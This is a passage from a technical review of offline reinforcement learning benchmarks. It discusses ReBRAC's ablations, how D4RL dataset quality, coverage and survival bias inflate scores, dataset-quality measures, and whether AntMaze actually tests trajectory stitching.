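Their *effective horizon* turns this into a graded measure. It rests on a simple planning procedure. At each time step, the procedure tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random continuations to the end of the episode, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With $A$ actions and episodes of length $T$, this takes $T^{2}A^{k}m$ simulated steps. Writing $m$ as a power of $A$ gives

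$$T^{2}A^{H},\qquad H=\min_{k}\big(k+\log_A m_k\big)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of continuations that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. $H$ is the effective horizon. It is small when a short search is enough and the best action stands out clearly from the noise. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, $H$ is about as long as the episode. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2.

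Looking one action ahead ($k=1$) corresponds to one round of improvement, and the paper notes that this resembles Brandfonbrener and colleagues' method. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Many others needed only a few more rounds of value updates.

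These results make it less surprising that one round achieves a lot, but they don't transfer directly to D4RL. The robots have continuous actions and too many states to list. The planning procedure can also gather as many new continuations as it needs, while an offline method has a fixed log. One round did worse than many on halfcheetah-random, which is the obvious test because its data come from an untrained policy. The method may be more responsible for that result than the environment, because the penalty keeps a one-step policy close to a clone that can hardly run. Most D4RL logs come from better policies, whose values probably rank actions better than a random policy's do.

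### Where ReBRAC's lead comes from

Later iterative methods do beat the one-step scores. The best test is ReBRAC, because *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports what each of its changes to TD3+BC contributes. It also retunes TD3+BC and tests both methods on ten new seeds. The table compares ReBRAC with tuned TD3+BC and with the best one-step score from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who used the same release of the locomotion data.

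| Dataset | ReBRAC | Lead over best one-step | Lead over tuned TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| hopper-medium | 102.0 | 18.7 | 41.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 82.5 | −4.4 | 4.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 51.0 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 98.1 | 4.0 | 43.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 77.3 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 101.1 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
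| hopper-medium-expert | 107.0 | 4.9 | 19.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 111.6 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| halfcheetah-random | 29.5 | 22.6 | −1.4 |
| hopper-random | 8.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| walker2d-random | 18.4 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| pen-cloned | 91.8 | 24.8 | 30.4 |

Over the twelve locomotion datasets, ReBRAC averages 71.0, the best one-step method 63.6 and tuned TD3+BC 57.5. CQL and IQL, at 61.6 and 61.2 in the same paper, also average less than the best one-step method. With the KL-penalised operator alone, instead of the best of three, the one-step average is 61.4. The leads on the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d and the tie on hopper-random are within the noise. The lead on pen-cloned is large, but ReBRAC's score there varies by 21.7 between seeds.

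ReBRAC keeps TD3+BC's actor-critic pattern, so the last column does not come from extra rounds. It comes from a third hidden layer in both networks, larger training batches on locomotion, a discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99 on AntMaze, a second penalty inside the training target, and *LayerNorm* in the Q-network. LayerNorm rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size. The paper removed these one at a time and reported averages over all datasets in each domain, with four seeds:

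| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| without LayerNorm | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| without the third layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 |
| without larger batches | 75.9 | – | – |
| with a discount of 0.99 | – | 21.0 | – |
| without the penalty in the target | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| tuned TD3+BC | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 |

LayerNorm matters most, while the penalty in the target, the only change to the learning rule itself, contributes almost nothing. But adding only LayerNorm to TD3+BC gives 71.4 on locomotion, no better than tuning, so the gain depends on the combination. The discount matters in the mazes because a reward 500 steps away keeps about 0.7% of its value at a discount of 0.99 and about 61% at 0.999.

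*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) explains why LayerNorm helps so much. When a network raises its estimate for one action, its estimates for other actions also change. In an ordinary network, the change can be larger for an extreme action far from the data than for the action being trained, and in the paper's small demonstration it was about 4.5 times larger. If the training target uses that extreme action, raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by about 4.5, so the gap widens with every update. The paper calls this *self-excitation*. LayerNorm makes the influence of an update fade with distance, which stops this feedback.

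Adding LayerNorm to Diffusion-QL, an actor-critic method with a more flexible policy network, raised its average AntMaze score from 29.6 to 80.8. With only 1% of the locomotion data, LayerNorm raised CQL's total score over nine datasets from about 50 to 300. With all the data, it changed the locomotion scores of the tested methods very little.

This loop should affect a one-step method much less, because its targets use only logged actions, and training on other rows of the dataset keeps correcting the value estimates for those actions. If this is right, LayerNorm mainly fixes a problem that iteration introduces.

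The reason for ReBRAC's lead differs by task. On halfcheetah-random, tuned TD3+BC does as well as ReBRAC, and both beat the one-step method by more than 20 points, so the gain comes from iteration, or at least from using a method that can move far from a clone of the random policy. On hopper-medium, tuned TD3+BC scores 60.9, well below the one-step method, and an iterative method leads only with ReBRAC's engineering changes. In AntMaze, both iteration and these changes seem necessary. The one-step method did poorly there in Emmons and colleagues' comparison, and tuned TD3+BC averages only 28.7. However, IQL averages 58.3 without ReBRAC's changes, while ReBRAC averages 76.8.

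Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, still treat it as an open question whether the compounding errors of Q-learning do more harm than using only the behaviour policy's values. The ReBRAC results don't settle this question for locomotion. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step method used two hidden layers, no LayerNorm and a single Q-network, and neither their paper nor the ReBRAC paper gives scores for a one-step method with ReBRAC's networks and batch size. Those scores would show how much of the remaining gap of 7.4 points per dataset comes from iteration.

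## What the datasets give away

A benchmark score depends on the dataset as well as the method. Some D4RL datasets contain so much good behaviour that a policy can score well by imitating the right part of them. In others, the points where episodes end early show what a policy should avoid, even with the rewards removed.

### Quality and coverage

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) describes a dataset with two numbers. One is *trajectory quality* (TQ), the average return of the dataset's trajectories, scaled linearly so that data from a random policy score 0 and data from the best online policy score 1.

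*State-action coverage* (SACo) counts the distinct state-action pairs in the log, $u_{s,a}(\mathcal D)$, and divides by the count in a reference log of the same size:

$$\mathrm{SACo}(\mathcal D)=\frac{u_{s,a}(\mathcal D)}{u_{s,a}(\mathcal D_{\text{ref}})}$$

Coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset divided by the number in a replay log, which holds everything an online learner experienced during training. In one run on a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout, the replay log held 62,737 distinct pairs and the expert's log held 5,809, so the expert data had a coverage of 0.09. Data from an expert that acted at random 20% of the time had a coverage of 0.61.

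Schweighofer and colleagues used six small environments with discrete actions and five kinds of log: random, expert, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, noisy expert, and replay. With five seeds each, that made 150 logs. They trained nine algorithms five times on every log, for 6,750 runs. The table averages the scores over the six environments, on a scale where the online policy scores 100. The two one-step methods, one bootstrapped and one Monte Carlo, have no penalty for leaving the data. The DQN family, based on the standard online method for discrete actions, is iterative and also unconstrained. The last column averages BCQ, CQL and CRR (a form of value-weighted cloning), which all stay near the data.

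| Log | Cloning | One-step, unconstrained | DQN family | Iterative, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 3.5 | 62.7 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| mixed | 12.5 | 73.7 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| noisy expert | 55.5 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 85.3 |
| replay | 68.3 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 94.4 |
| expert | 71.5 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 71.1 |

Cloning improves with quality and hardly responds to coverage. The DQN family needs coverage and collapses on expert data, where it has seen too few alternatives to know that they are bad. The constrained methods cope with either kind of log. On expert data they tie with cloning because they have nearly become cloning: BCQ can choose only among actions like those in the log, and a greedy expert takes one action per state. The one-step methods collapse there too, so what protects a method on narrow data is the constraint, however many rounds it runs. (All these scores are the best evaluation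 during training, which favours unstable methods.)

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports the same contrast. DQN was unreliable even on data rich in reward until the experimenters enforced coverage, while CQL did not benefit substantially from it. Random behaviour doesn't guarantee high coverage, though. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy tries every action but only in the states it can reach. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the random log had only about a quarter as many distinct state-action pairs as the replay log.

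On D4RL's locomotion tasks, TQ is the normalised score of the data divided by 100. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) lists these scores for the v2 release. The random logs score about 0, medium-replay 15 to 27, medium 41 to 62, medium-expert 64 to 83 and expert 88 to 109. To place the older v0 logs on their map, Schweighofer and colleagues divided each continuous state and action variable into bins. They took the methods' scores from the CQL paper. Cloning again did better on higher-quality logs. Soft actor-critic, the unconstrained online algorithm, beat a random policy only on logs with high coverage. Unlike in the small environments, no method came close to the online agent without a large share of expert data. Schweighofer and colleagues guess that useful robot behaviour occupies a small part of the state-action space, so most rows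 in a dataset with broad coverage fall outside it.

### Logs with a good part

An average hides how the good behaviour is distributed, and that decides whether a filter works. Hopper's medium-expert log joins a million steps from a medium policy to a million from an expert. According to Li and colleagues' figures, a medium run lasts 457 steps on average and an expert run 973, because the medium robot falls sooner. The log therefore contains about 2,190 medium runs and 1,030 expert runs, and 32% of its trajectories are expert. That share reproduces the log's average score:

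$$0.32\times108.5+0.68\times44.3\approx 64.8$$

Keeping only the top 10% leaves about 320 runs, nearly all of which should come from the expert. This is in effect a small expert dataset, and cloning does very well on expert data (110.6 on hopper-expert). Cloning the unfiltered mixture gave 53.6, about the same as cloning the medium data alone. One number per trajectory is enough to sort the runs, so there is no need to estimate action values. On HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps, exactly half the runs come from the expert.

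Filtering helps little on the medium logs, because one policy produced every run and the best runs were largely lucky. In Emmons and colleagues' comparison, it raised the medium average by only 1.2 points, compared with 32.6 on medium-expert. Medium-replay logs fall in between, with some good runs among many poor ones. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) also filters by whole episode, discarding the poor ones before training an actor-critic method on the rest, which speeds up learning and can improve the result. A score from such a pipeline combines the effects of the filter and the value learning.

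The source of the data also matters. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned up to ten methods on each of 114 datasets, mostly from Minari, and grouped the 57 continuous-control datasets by source. IQL did best on data from reinforcement-learning policies, Decision Transformer on data from cloned policies, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and ACT, a cloning method that predicts short sequences of actions, on human data. They compared the groups' rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was about 0.17 between sources, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Four of the five source groups have only four to eight datasets, so the individual winners are uncertain. On the Atari games, where they tested the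 methods with discrete-action versions, filtered cloning came first and plain cloning second.

Omi and colleagues left out the datasets that every method solved trivially. This makes their leaderboard more informative, but it also means the leaderboard can't be used to count saturated datasets.

### Training on the wrong rewards

Filtering still requires the true rewards, but Li and colleagues trained standard offline methods on false ones. They replaced every reward in the D4RL locomotion logs with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then measured the trained policies by the true reward, with ten seeds and 50 episodes per seed.

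The table shows the results for ATAC, an actor-critic method whose critic rates the policy as low as the logged data allow.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
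| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, a method trained with a reward that in effect favored hopping backwards or falling over scored 91.5, higher than it scored with the correct reward. On the expert datasets for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all the methods reached expert level with wrong rewards.

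### Why it works

Pessimistic methods give low values to actions the data do not support, and bootstrapping carries those low values back to the steps that lead there. Suppose all rewards are zero, the discount is 0.99, and the critic assigns −100 to anything outside the data. A state ten steps before the logged run ends is then worth $-100\times0.99^{10}$, or about −90, while a state 500 steps before the end is worth about −0.7. The policy learns to prefer actions followed by more logged steps, even though every reward is zero.

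Li and colleagues call this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem,

$$\max_\pi\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\mathbb 1[\mu(s,a)=0]$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the log contains, $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's expected total of that reward from the start, and the cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair the behaviour policy never visits. The policy maximises the logged reward only among behaviours that stay inside the data for the whole run. With zero rewards, all such behaviours count as equally good.

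Staying inside the data leads to good behaviour in some tasks but not others. In Hopper and Walker2d, a run ends when the robot falls, so the longer runs are the successful ones. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*, and find that on hopper-medium the score is almost proportional to the length of the run. The scores fit their explanation closely. The medium Hopper policy scores 44.3 in an average of 457 steps, and at the same pace it would score about 96 if it stayed up for all 1,000. ATAC trained with zero rewards stayed up for 999.7 steps on average and scored 94.0. The same calculation gives about 74 for walker2d-medium, where ATAC scored 76.6.

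Cloning copies the action for each state but ignores where the action leads, so the cloned Hopper falls after 541 steps on average. A small gridworld in the paper shows the same difference between cloning and a pessimistic method. In its data, a trajectory ends when it touches lava, while one that reaches the key can stay there forever. Cloning fails, but the pessimistic method finds the key with each of the three wrong rewards.

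Negated rewards work against survival because each further step of hopping lowers the return, so the penalty has to outweigh them. ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as twice the worst possible return. PSPI, a closely related method with the same settings, also did well on hopper-medium with negated rewards, scoring 89.4.

### Where it fails

HalfCheetah cannot fall, and every run in its datasets lasts 1,000 steps. A policy can stay within the data by running like any of the logged policies, good or bad. When trained with wrong rewards, ATAC roughly matched behavior cloning on the medium dataset and scored about half as much as it did with true rewards on medium-expert. On halfcheetah-random, it scored 2.2 with every reward, including the true one.

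The medium-replay logs for Hopper and Walker2d come from many policies, so they contain many ways to survive. ATAC scored 18 to 53 points lower there when trained on the wrong rewards, though it still beat cloning by a wide margin. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes a practical setting similar to HalfCheetah, factory scheduling, where all solutions take the same number of steps and the reward matches the objective exactly. In that setting, the dataset's coverage predicts performance better than its quality does.

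The effect also depends on the method. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 2.0 with zero rewards and 81.4 with the true rewards. With zero rewards, it also failed on nearly every other Walker2d dataset except the expert one. IQL was less fragile but rarely gained from survival. On hopper-medium it scored between 53 and 63 with any reward, about the same as behavior cloning.

On halfcheetah-medium-expert, Decision Transformer scored 78.8 with the true rewards and 78.3 with negated ones, so conditioning on a high return cannot explain its lead over behavior cloning, which scored 67.9. The lead probably comes from its larger network or from the twenty past steps it takes as input. Returns did help on hopper-medium-replay, where replacing the rewards with zeros lowered its score from 84.0 to 60.7.

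The data for Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks, have another kind of bias, which Li and colleagues created by ending each run at success and marking the end as terminal. Without that marker, all runs last 500 steps and the data generally have no such bias. In the peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded in 58% of attempts, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. On bin-picking and box-closing, cloning beat ATAC under the true reward.

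Two details of the D4RL experiment slightly weaken its evidence. For Hopper and Walker2d, the wrong-reward runs also omitted the rows in which the robot falls, because including them would make falling look like an ending the data supports. With true rewards, ATAC does about as well without these rows (88.1 on hopper-medium), but CQL drops from 85.0 to 46.3, so some of CQL's failures are unrelated to the rewards. The experimenters also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, using the true score in the simulator. This gave the wrong-reward runs some information about the true reward, though only through a choice among at most four settings.

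### Reading a score after this

A high score on hopper-medium is weak evidence that a method has learned from rewards. Cloning scores about 53 there, the best one-step method 83 and ReBRAC 102. A robot that moved at the same speed as in the data and never fell would score about 96, so most of the difference in scores between methods could reflect how well each avoids falling.

Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as a control, and they turn the result into a measure of the dataset's bias:

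$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\{\hat J^{*}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}$$

$\hat J^{*}$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the returns with each wrong reward. If $\hat J^{*}$ is 100, ATAC's scores give 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium. The value depends on the method as well as the dataset, since CQL's scores on hopper-medium give only 1.6.

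These results don't make value learning unnecessary on hopper-medium. ATAC with zero rewards beat cloning by 41 points on the same data, and unlike cloning it has a learned Q-function, which lets it account for the edge of the data hundreds of steps ahead. The zero-reward control removes the information in the rewards but keeps value learning, and filtered cloning does the opposite. The two controls can give different results: on halfcheetah-medium-expert, ATAC's score falls from 91.5 to 46.4 or less without rewards, yet filtered cloning does well using only each run's total reward. A dataset on which both controls score poorly is a much better test of iterative value learning than one on which both do well.

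### Judging a dataset before training

All of these diagnoses require training policies, and most require a simulator to test them. Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, try to estimate how useful a log will be without either. Their measure, the *Bellman–Wasserstein distance* (BWD), compares the logged actions with random ones. It first fits the behaviour policy's Q-function with a short run of SARSA. It then draws random actions $a'$ for the logged states and pairs them with the logged actions $a$ at a cost of

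$$c=Q^{\mu}(s,a')-\|a'-a\|^2$$

Optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions with the smallest total difference between paired points, uses two small networks to find the best pairing. The calculation takes about ten minutes on an old graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a policy.

They checked the measure against an "oracle" score, the average result of seven offline methods, including cloning, the one-step method, CQL and IQL. On logs they generated themselves, BWD correlated more strongly with this score than the average reward, Q-value or advantage did. Their published values for the fifteen D4RL locomotion logs give Pearson correlations between BWD and the score of 0.99 on HalfCheetah, 0.95 on Hopper and above 0.99 on Walker2d.

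Average reward per step does nearly as well as BWD on the same logs, with 0.97, 0.93 and 0.99, and it ranks the five logs for each robot in the same order. This is probably because of how BWD is calculated. Every random action has to be paired with something, so the Q-term adds up to the same total whatever the pairing. Only the distance term depends on the pairing, and for Hopper's three torques, each between −1 and 1, it cannot exceed 12, while BWD on the Hopper logs runs from 22 to 391. BWD is therefore mostly the estimated value of random actions under the behaviour policy, which grows with the quality of the data.

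Both measures wrongly rate hopper-medium above hopper-medium-replay. The seven methods average 62.2 on the medium log and 75.9 on the replay log, even though the replay log's average run is far worse. The replay log does better because its runs are more varied, which a measure of quality does not capture. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had proposed looking for logs whose best trajectories far exceed their average, or which contain a lot of exploration, and hopper-medium-replay fits both descriptions. The oracle score is also of limited use for comparing methods, because it averages cloning with six methods that learn values. It can predict that a log will yield good policies, but not whether value learning will be needed to get them.

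## Stitching, and whether the tasks require it

If the best behaviour appears in a log only in pieces, a method that copies whole runs cannot find it, even if the runs are filtered first. Joining the pieces is called stitching, and researchers usually credit this ability to iterative value learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard account, in which value learning can carry the value of a good state backwards along a run that was poor overall, while Decision Transformer imitates sequences that occurred and may not produce a combination that never occurred. On this account, a benchmark separates value learning from sequence imitation when its tasks require stitching. AntMaze is the usual example, and *GoldenStart* (2026) still describes it as a test of this ability.

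The account could fail in two places. D4RL's mazes may not require stitching, and methods that don't bootstrap may be able to stitch anyway.

### Several meanings of one word

The A-to-B-to-C picture of stitching leaves a lot open. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, list three abilities that go by the name:

- Finding a good path that is rare in the log, by assembling more examples of it from other runs. This makes better use of limited data.
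- Evaluating policies other than the behaviour policy, and improving on them over many rounds.
- Finding a path between two states that never occur in the same trajectory, however much data the same policies produce.

SARSA-style values, which average over the logged next actions, give a method the first and third abilities. This is why a one-step method that bootstraps could do some stitching in the two-decision example. Only Q-learning, which backs up the best action, gives the second ability. The rest of this section is mostly about the third, which Ghugare and colleagues study.

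*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that learn to reach any requested goal, distinguishes *goal stitching* from ordinary stitching. Ordinary stitching combines the good parts of worse runs into a better one, so it is useful only when the logged runs are imperfect. Goal stitching can be necessary even if every logged run is optimal. For example, if each expert demonstration moves only one block, a robot asked to move two must join two demonstrations.

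The pieces can also meet in different ways. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, define the cases by what the training data contain and what the test asks for:

| Case | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No stitching | complete runs between other starts and goals | a new start and goal |
| Exact stitching | a run from $s$ to $w$ and a run from $w$ to $g$, none from $s$ to $g$ | from $s$ to $g$ |
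| Generalised stitching | a run from $s$ to $w'$ and a run from $w''$ to $g$, with no waypoint in common | from $s$ to $g$ |

### How value crosses from one trajectory to another

Suppose one logged walk goes from A to a junction W in 30 steps and earns nothing, while another passes through W and reaches a reward of 1 after 50 more steps. With a discount of 0.99, bootstrapping gradually raises the estimate at W to $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. The first walk's transition into W uses that estimate in its target, so the value propagates back along the walk and gives A about 0.45. A Monte Carlo estimate for A is zero, because the walk from A earned nothing.

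If the log also contains failed walks from W, less value reaches A, unless the method gives more weight to the successful walk, as IQL does with a high expectile.

The length of the backup affects how easily value can pass from one logged path to another. Some methods add up several logged rewards before using their own estimate at a later state, which reduces the error that accumulates over long tasks. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) shows the drawback in a 4 by 4 grid. The log contains two flawed paths, and the best route joins good segments of both. One path begins with a good move but soon hits a penalty of −2. With three-step backups, the penalty counts against the first move, and the square it leads to gets a negative value. A one-step backup can switch to the other path before the penalty. The paper's method learns how long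 each backup should be.

Methods that must reach arbitrary goals have a further problem: the dataset contains no reward for most pairs of state and goal. Q-learning methods pick goals at random from the whole dataset and recompute the rewards, so a state from one trajectory can be paired with a goal from another. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that most of these random pairs only provide examples of not reaching the goal, and that training on them can produce a worse policy than omitting them.

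This assumes that two trajectories pass through the same state, which happens in a small grid. In Hopper, a state is eleven continuous numbers, and two runs almost never produce the same eleven. In AntMaze, two trajectories may cross the same spot with the robot's legs in different positions. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path hardly ever does. In their terms, nearly all stitching in continuous control is generalised stitching.

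When two runs come close without sharing a state, value spreads between them only because the network gives similar estimates to similar states. Training on a state in one run also changes the estimate for a nearby state in the other, and bootstrapping carries that change back to earlier states in that run. The Bellman equation explains the bootstrapping but not the generalisation between nearby states. That generalisation can also be wrong, since two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have similar coordinates but may be a hundred steps apart. If generalisation helps join the runs, a method that doesn't bootstrap might get some of the benefit too.

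### When return-conditioning is near-optimal

The closed form for return-conditioned learning, given earlier, shows what policy the method finds with unlimited data. In the same 2022 paper, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove when that policy is close to the best one. Let $f(s_1)$ be the return the user requests at the start $s_1$. The theorem has three conditions:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, a logged run earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
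- *Near determinism*: in any step, the chance that the next state or reward differs from a fixed function of state and action is at most $\epsilon$.
- *Consistency*: the request falls by each reward as it arrives, as in Decision Transformer.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and runs of $H$ steps, the shortfall is then bounded by

$$\mathbb E\big[f(s_1)\big]-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\Big)H^2$$

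If the environment is fully deterministic, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy earns exactly the return the user asks for. But the user can only ask for a return that the log contains, so the policy is guaranteed the best possible return only if the log already contains a best possible run from every start. The guarantee therefore covers only problems that need no stitching. Randomness weakens the guarantee quickly. With 1,000 steps, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\alpha_f=0.1$, the bound is 12,000, while no run can earn more than 1,000.

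Random rewards can mislead a policy conditioned on return, as a problem with a single decision shows. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad action does so with probability 0.1. The behaviour policy takes the good action only 10% of the time. Among logged runs with a return of 1, half took the good action ($0.1\times0.9$) and half took the bad one ($0.9\times0.1$). A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks between them at random and averages 0.5. Conditioning on a return of 0 does worse. A one-step method compares the average returns, 0.9 and 0.1, and takes the good action every time.

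Return coverage matters more for the D4RL robots because they move deterministically, and it can be very poor even without randomness. In another of the paper's examples, the first action leads to one of two branches. The right action earns 1 per step on the good branch and 0.5 on the bad one, but the behaviour policy chooses it 10% of the time on the good branch and 50% on the bad one. A return of 5 takes five right actions on the good branch and ten on the bad one, yet it is about 98 times as common after the bad first action. Requesting 5 therefore sends the policy to the bad branch. In a run of 20 steps, only a request above 10 identifies the good branch, and fewer than one logged run in ten billion earns that much. Value learning needs only rows that show the right action in each branch, and the log has plenty of them.

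Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested whether a real network could get around these limits by extrapolating. They used a point that moves in a plane with a wall, and a dataset in which some runs go up from the start while others go from the left edge to the goal. RvS, the method of Emmons and colleagues, did almost as well as the value-learning methods, but only because copying the usual action from the start happened to lead to the path of the runs from the left edge. When the dataset also contained runs that go right from the start, RvS failed and did no better than filtered cloning. Decision Transformer failed even on the easier dataset because it conditions on the whole history, and no run with that history turned towards the goal. TD3+BC, which learns values iteratively, also did poorly on the harder dataset, perhaps because its cloning term pulled it towards the distracting runs.

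### Why more data does not help

More data does not fix the problem for goal-conditioned methods either. Ghugare and colleagues show why with a five-state example. One data-collecting policy goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. No run goes from 2 to 4, even with infinite data, so goal-conditioned behavioral cloning never trains on that pair. The data do contain both parts of the route, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, so a policy cloned from the pooled data without goals heads towards state 4 half the time when it starts in state 2.

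They use this difference to define what they call *combinatorial generalisation*. Let $f(s,g)$ be a policy's success in reaching $g$ from $s$. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb E_{(s,g)\sim\text{clone}}\big[f(s,g)\big]\;-\;\mathbb E_{(s,g)\sim\text{logged runs}}\big[f(s,g)\big]$$

The first average uses state-goal pairs that the pooled clone would connect, and the second uses pairs that single logged runs connect. Each state is equally common in both distributions, so a method can see every state and every goal in training and still fail on a new pairing of them. Supervised learning guarantees good results only on pairs like those in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover the first average.

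Their remedy gives the clone new pairs without learning any values. It takes a logged state, its action and a goal that the run reached later, finds a state near that goal in any trajectory, and picks a new goal from later in that trajectory. The clone then learns that the logged action is also right for the new goal. In the example, the clone learns that the first action from 2 leads to 4, because 3 lies on both paths. The method finds nearby states by clustering all states by distance, which brings back the thin-wall problem. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead gives the supervised method a maximised Q-value as an input. This brings back some value learning, and the paper still lists closing the remaining gap as future work.

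### Whether AntMaze tests stitching

Ghugare and colleagues looked at where D4RL's data-collecting policies start and where they go, and found that most of the start and goal pairs used in testing already occur in the training data. A method can therefore score well without connecting states that never appear together in a single run. The researchers suggest this is why outcome-conditioned cloning had done so well on the mazes.

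The direction of travel in the data also provides a shortcut. In the top row of the smallest maze, the data-collecting robot always moves right, so a policy can copy the usual direction at each place and ignore the goal. Ghugare and colleagues showed the effect of such a shortcut by training Decision Transformer on a seven-state problem that requires stitching. All ten training runs succeeded because the correct action depended only on the state. When they made the data-collecting policies random enough that the correct action also depended on the goal, all ten failed. On the five-state version, three of ten succeeded before the change and none after it.

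The evaluation also adds a bias. D4RL always starts the ant in the bottom left of the maze and puts the goal in the top right, even for the "diverse" data, whose trajectories have random starts and goals. *Planning Transformer* (2024) found that policies score higher with this setup than with random goals, because the ant tends to move towards the top right corner anyway.

To test stitching properly, Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the same ball and ant mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, which overlapped slightly with others, and moved in both directions along a corridor. The test tasks required going from one region to another. Decision Transformer and RvS both performed poorly. The new training pairs improved their results on five of the six mazes, and by a factor of up to 2.5 across all ten environments, which included mazes seen from above as images.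 Training Decision Transformer on ten million steps instead of one million hardly helped, and neither did using a deeper network.

These experiments show that plain outcome-conditioned cloning fails on the new mazes. The comparison included no value-learning method, so the claim that bootstrapping would succeed rests on the theory.

Park and colleagues accept the criticism of AntMaze, and in their summary of earlier benchmarks they mark it as not testing goal stitching. Their own runs on the original large maze support this. Contrastive RL, a one-step method with Monte Carlo values, reached the goal in 79% of attempts on the diverse data and 74% on the play data. Goal-conditioned IQL, which bootstraps and iterates, reached it in 64% and 55%, and goal-conditioned cloning in 41% and 39%. The spread between seeds was 4 to 11 points, so contrastive RL probably outperformed IQL, but not certainly.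 If reaching the goal had required joining trajectories through bootstrapped values, though, contrastive RL should have been well behind.

AntMaze may still require stitching. In the scores above, IQL and ReBRAC beat cloning and return-conditioning by wide margins on the medium and large mazes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) attributed the gap to stitching, since the behaviour policy wanders. *QHyer* (2026) plots an example on the medium maze in which IQL reaches the goal while Decision Transformer drifts to the wrong corner. The same paper also gives a different reason for the gap, which is that every failed walk has a return of zero, so the return doesn't distinguish a walk that nearly reached the goal from one that went the wrong way. The comparison by Emmons and colleagues points to this second reason, because conditioning on the goal instead of the return roughly doubled the average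 AntMaze score without any value learning.

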